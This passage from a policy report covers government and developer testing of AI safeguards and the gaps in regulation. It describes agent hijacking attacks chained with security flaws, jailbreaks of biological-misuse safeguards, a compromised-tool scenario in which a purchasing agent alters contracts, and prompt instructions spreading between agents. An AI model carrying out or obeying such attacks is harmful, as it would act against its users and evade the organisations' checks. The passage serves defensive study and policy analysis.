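The testing has nevertheless uncovered serious problems. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user, and attacked the released version in July 2025. It found two conventional security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. CAISI bypassed those protections by combining the flaws with an agent hijacking attack. This would have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in.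 The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Testing only the model or only the conventional software would probably have missed this attack.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI switched off account bans so that the testers could keep working. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that UK AISI thought normal monitoring would probably have led to a ban. This evidence is useful because the published tests of task splitting leave out account monitoring, but it concerns jailbreaks rather than task splitting.

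Both bodies publish research, but much of what the public knows about their tests of particular models comes from the developers. OpenAI, for example, reported UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5. It did not need UK AISI to confirm the repair before releasing that model. When a developer reports no result from UK AISI, as with GPT-6 Astra, readers can't tell whether the institute tested the safeguards.

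### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Governments can also influence a release without a formal testing rule. Before launching GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the models only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. It planned to make the models generally available within weeks and to continue testing in the meantime.

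In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't connect the request to a failed test or a legal order. The request came in late June, two weeks after a government ban had led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. The ban gave OpenAI good reason to agree, although there is no direct evidence that it influenced the company.

A limited preview gives a developer time to find weaknesses while few people can exploit them. But the government published no standard that GPT-5.6 had to meet before general release, so other developers could learn little from the case about which results would satisfy officials.

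### Guidance for organisations that use agents

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint advice for organisations that build or use agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems.

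One of their examples is a purchasing agent with access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then exploits the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

To limit such damage, the agencies advise organisations to check permissions at every action, restrict agents to approved tools, keep logs that agents can't alter and make it possible to undo what an agent has done. They also recommend explicit limits on the steps an agent can take, an approach similar to CaMeL's. They suggest filters for prompt injection but expect input controls to give only partial protection.

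Organisations should have a red team attack an agent before deploying it, then expand its access gradually and keep testing it. They should require a person to approve high-stakes actions. For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies suggest approval by several agents. That may add little protection if the agents use the same model or read the same planted text. In experiments, instructions have already spread between individually protected agents.

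The advice is not binding, and it doesn't specify how low the attack success rate must be for an agent to be safe enough to use. Taken literally, the restriction to low-risk tasks would rule out many common uses, such as letting a coding agent change important software. Organisations that ignore the restriction for that reason can still follow the advice on permissions and logs.

### The International AI Safety Report

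The *International AI Safety Report* summarises research for governments. Experts nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD advise its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In a November 2025 update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) conclude that safeguards have improved but that how well they prevent harm is often uncertain. Models change so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data.

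The update reports that skilled attackers can get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. This figure comes from prompt injection results for models released between April 2024 and July 2025, so it shouldn't be applied to safeguards in general. It is also almost certainly too high for the best current models on tests of this kind, because Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had much lower rates on a later benchmark, although that benchmark used different attacks.

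Bengio and colleagues recommend combining safeguards so that one can stop an attack that another misses. This works best if the safeguards fail independently. One safeguard can also weaken another, as Fable 5.1's fallback system shows.

They think that methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models are immature. In 2025 they estimated that these models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and by December 2026 Raschka estimated the gap at about three months. Developers therefore have less time to solve the problem before more capable models become available for anyone to modify.

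### Gaps in the current rules

There is no common pass mark, so it is hard to say what counts as a bad result. If a regulator required attacks to succeed less than 5% of the time, Fable 5.1 would pass on the Arena-based benchmark and Anthropic's browser test but fail the coding test against the stronger attacker, even with injection probes. A pass mark is of little use unless the regulator also specifies the attacker, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use.

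A pass mark for misuse would be harder still to set, because the danger of a jailbreak depends on the uplift it gives.

Duties also differ between open-weight developers. Amazon, the developer of Ergo, has signed the EU's Code. If Ergo counts as a model with systemic risk, Amazon has committed to testing Ergo's safeguards against attacks such as fine-tuning, and the AI Office may have unpublished results. Moonshot, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the European Commission's list of signatories. The Act can still apply to them, but they have not made the Code's more specific commitments.

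The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares eight AI developers. It lists safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, all of which publish open-weight models. The comparison dates from November 2025, so some of those three may have published a framework since.

Enforcement is also weaker after an open-weight release. The AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a model, but withdrawal doesn't delete the copies people have downloaded.

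Models that customers fine-tune get even less attention. The Code requires developers to reassess a model when they make a material change to it, and encourages them to cooperate with companies that modify it. But it sets no specific test for a customer's own version. OpenAI and Microsoft check models that customers fine-tune on their services, but there may be nobody checking a model that someone downloads and fine-tunes.

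### Whether test standards should be binding

Developers can currently test against a weak attacker, allow few attempts or emphasise the most favourable result. A binding standard would make their results easier to compare and protect careful companies from competitors that save time by testing less. According to Uuk, EU officials have warned that competition is pushing powerful models onto the market without enough safety testing.

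In November 2026, three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to enforce the rules fully. They argued that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify those declarations. For example, a regulator could have tested whether, as Anthropic expected, a weaker model could produce comparable exploits without Fable 5.1's help.

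The main objection is that fixed tests soon go out of date. CAISI concluded from its hijacking experiments that "evaluations need to be adaptive". Claude Opus 5 had good results in July 2026, but a stronger attacker overturned them less than two months later. Under a law based on the July tests, the model would have been approved on evidence that was about to become obsolete. Developers could also train their models to pass a fixed test without making them much safer against new attacks.

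Updating the rules is slow by comparison. The leaders of the EU's drafting groups suggested reviewing the safety chapter about every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. They also warned that the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, 10^25 operations of training compute, was becoming outdated. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggested hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years.

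This objection is strong against writing a list of attacks into law, but weaker against making testing compulsory. The Code already requires state-of-the-art methods instead of naming particular benchmarks. That keeps it flexible, but also leads to arguments about what counts as state of the art.

A more precise rule could set the test procedure without fixing the list of attacks. It could require an independent attacker who adapts to the safeguards, a minimum number of attempts, and results with the safeguards on and off. For attacks that split a task between models, it could require a comparison with what the weaker model achieves alone. It should also cover how often safeguards block harmless requests, since a limit on successful attacks alone would favor models that refuse too much.

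Scores would still be hard to compare over time, because harder attacks can raise the success rate against an unchanged model, as they did for Opus 5. Testers could check whether a new model had improved by running the same new attacks against its predecessor, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

A regulator would also need staff who can attack a model about as well as its developer. The leaders of the drafting groups wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They recommended copying UK AISI, which had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, hiring quickly and paying far more than government normally does.
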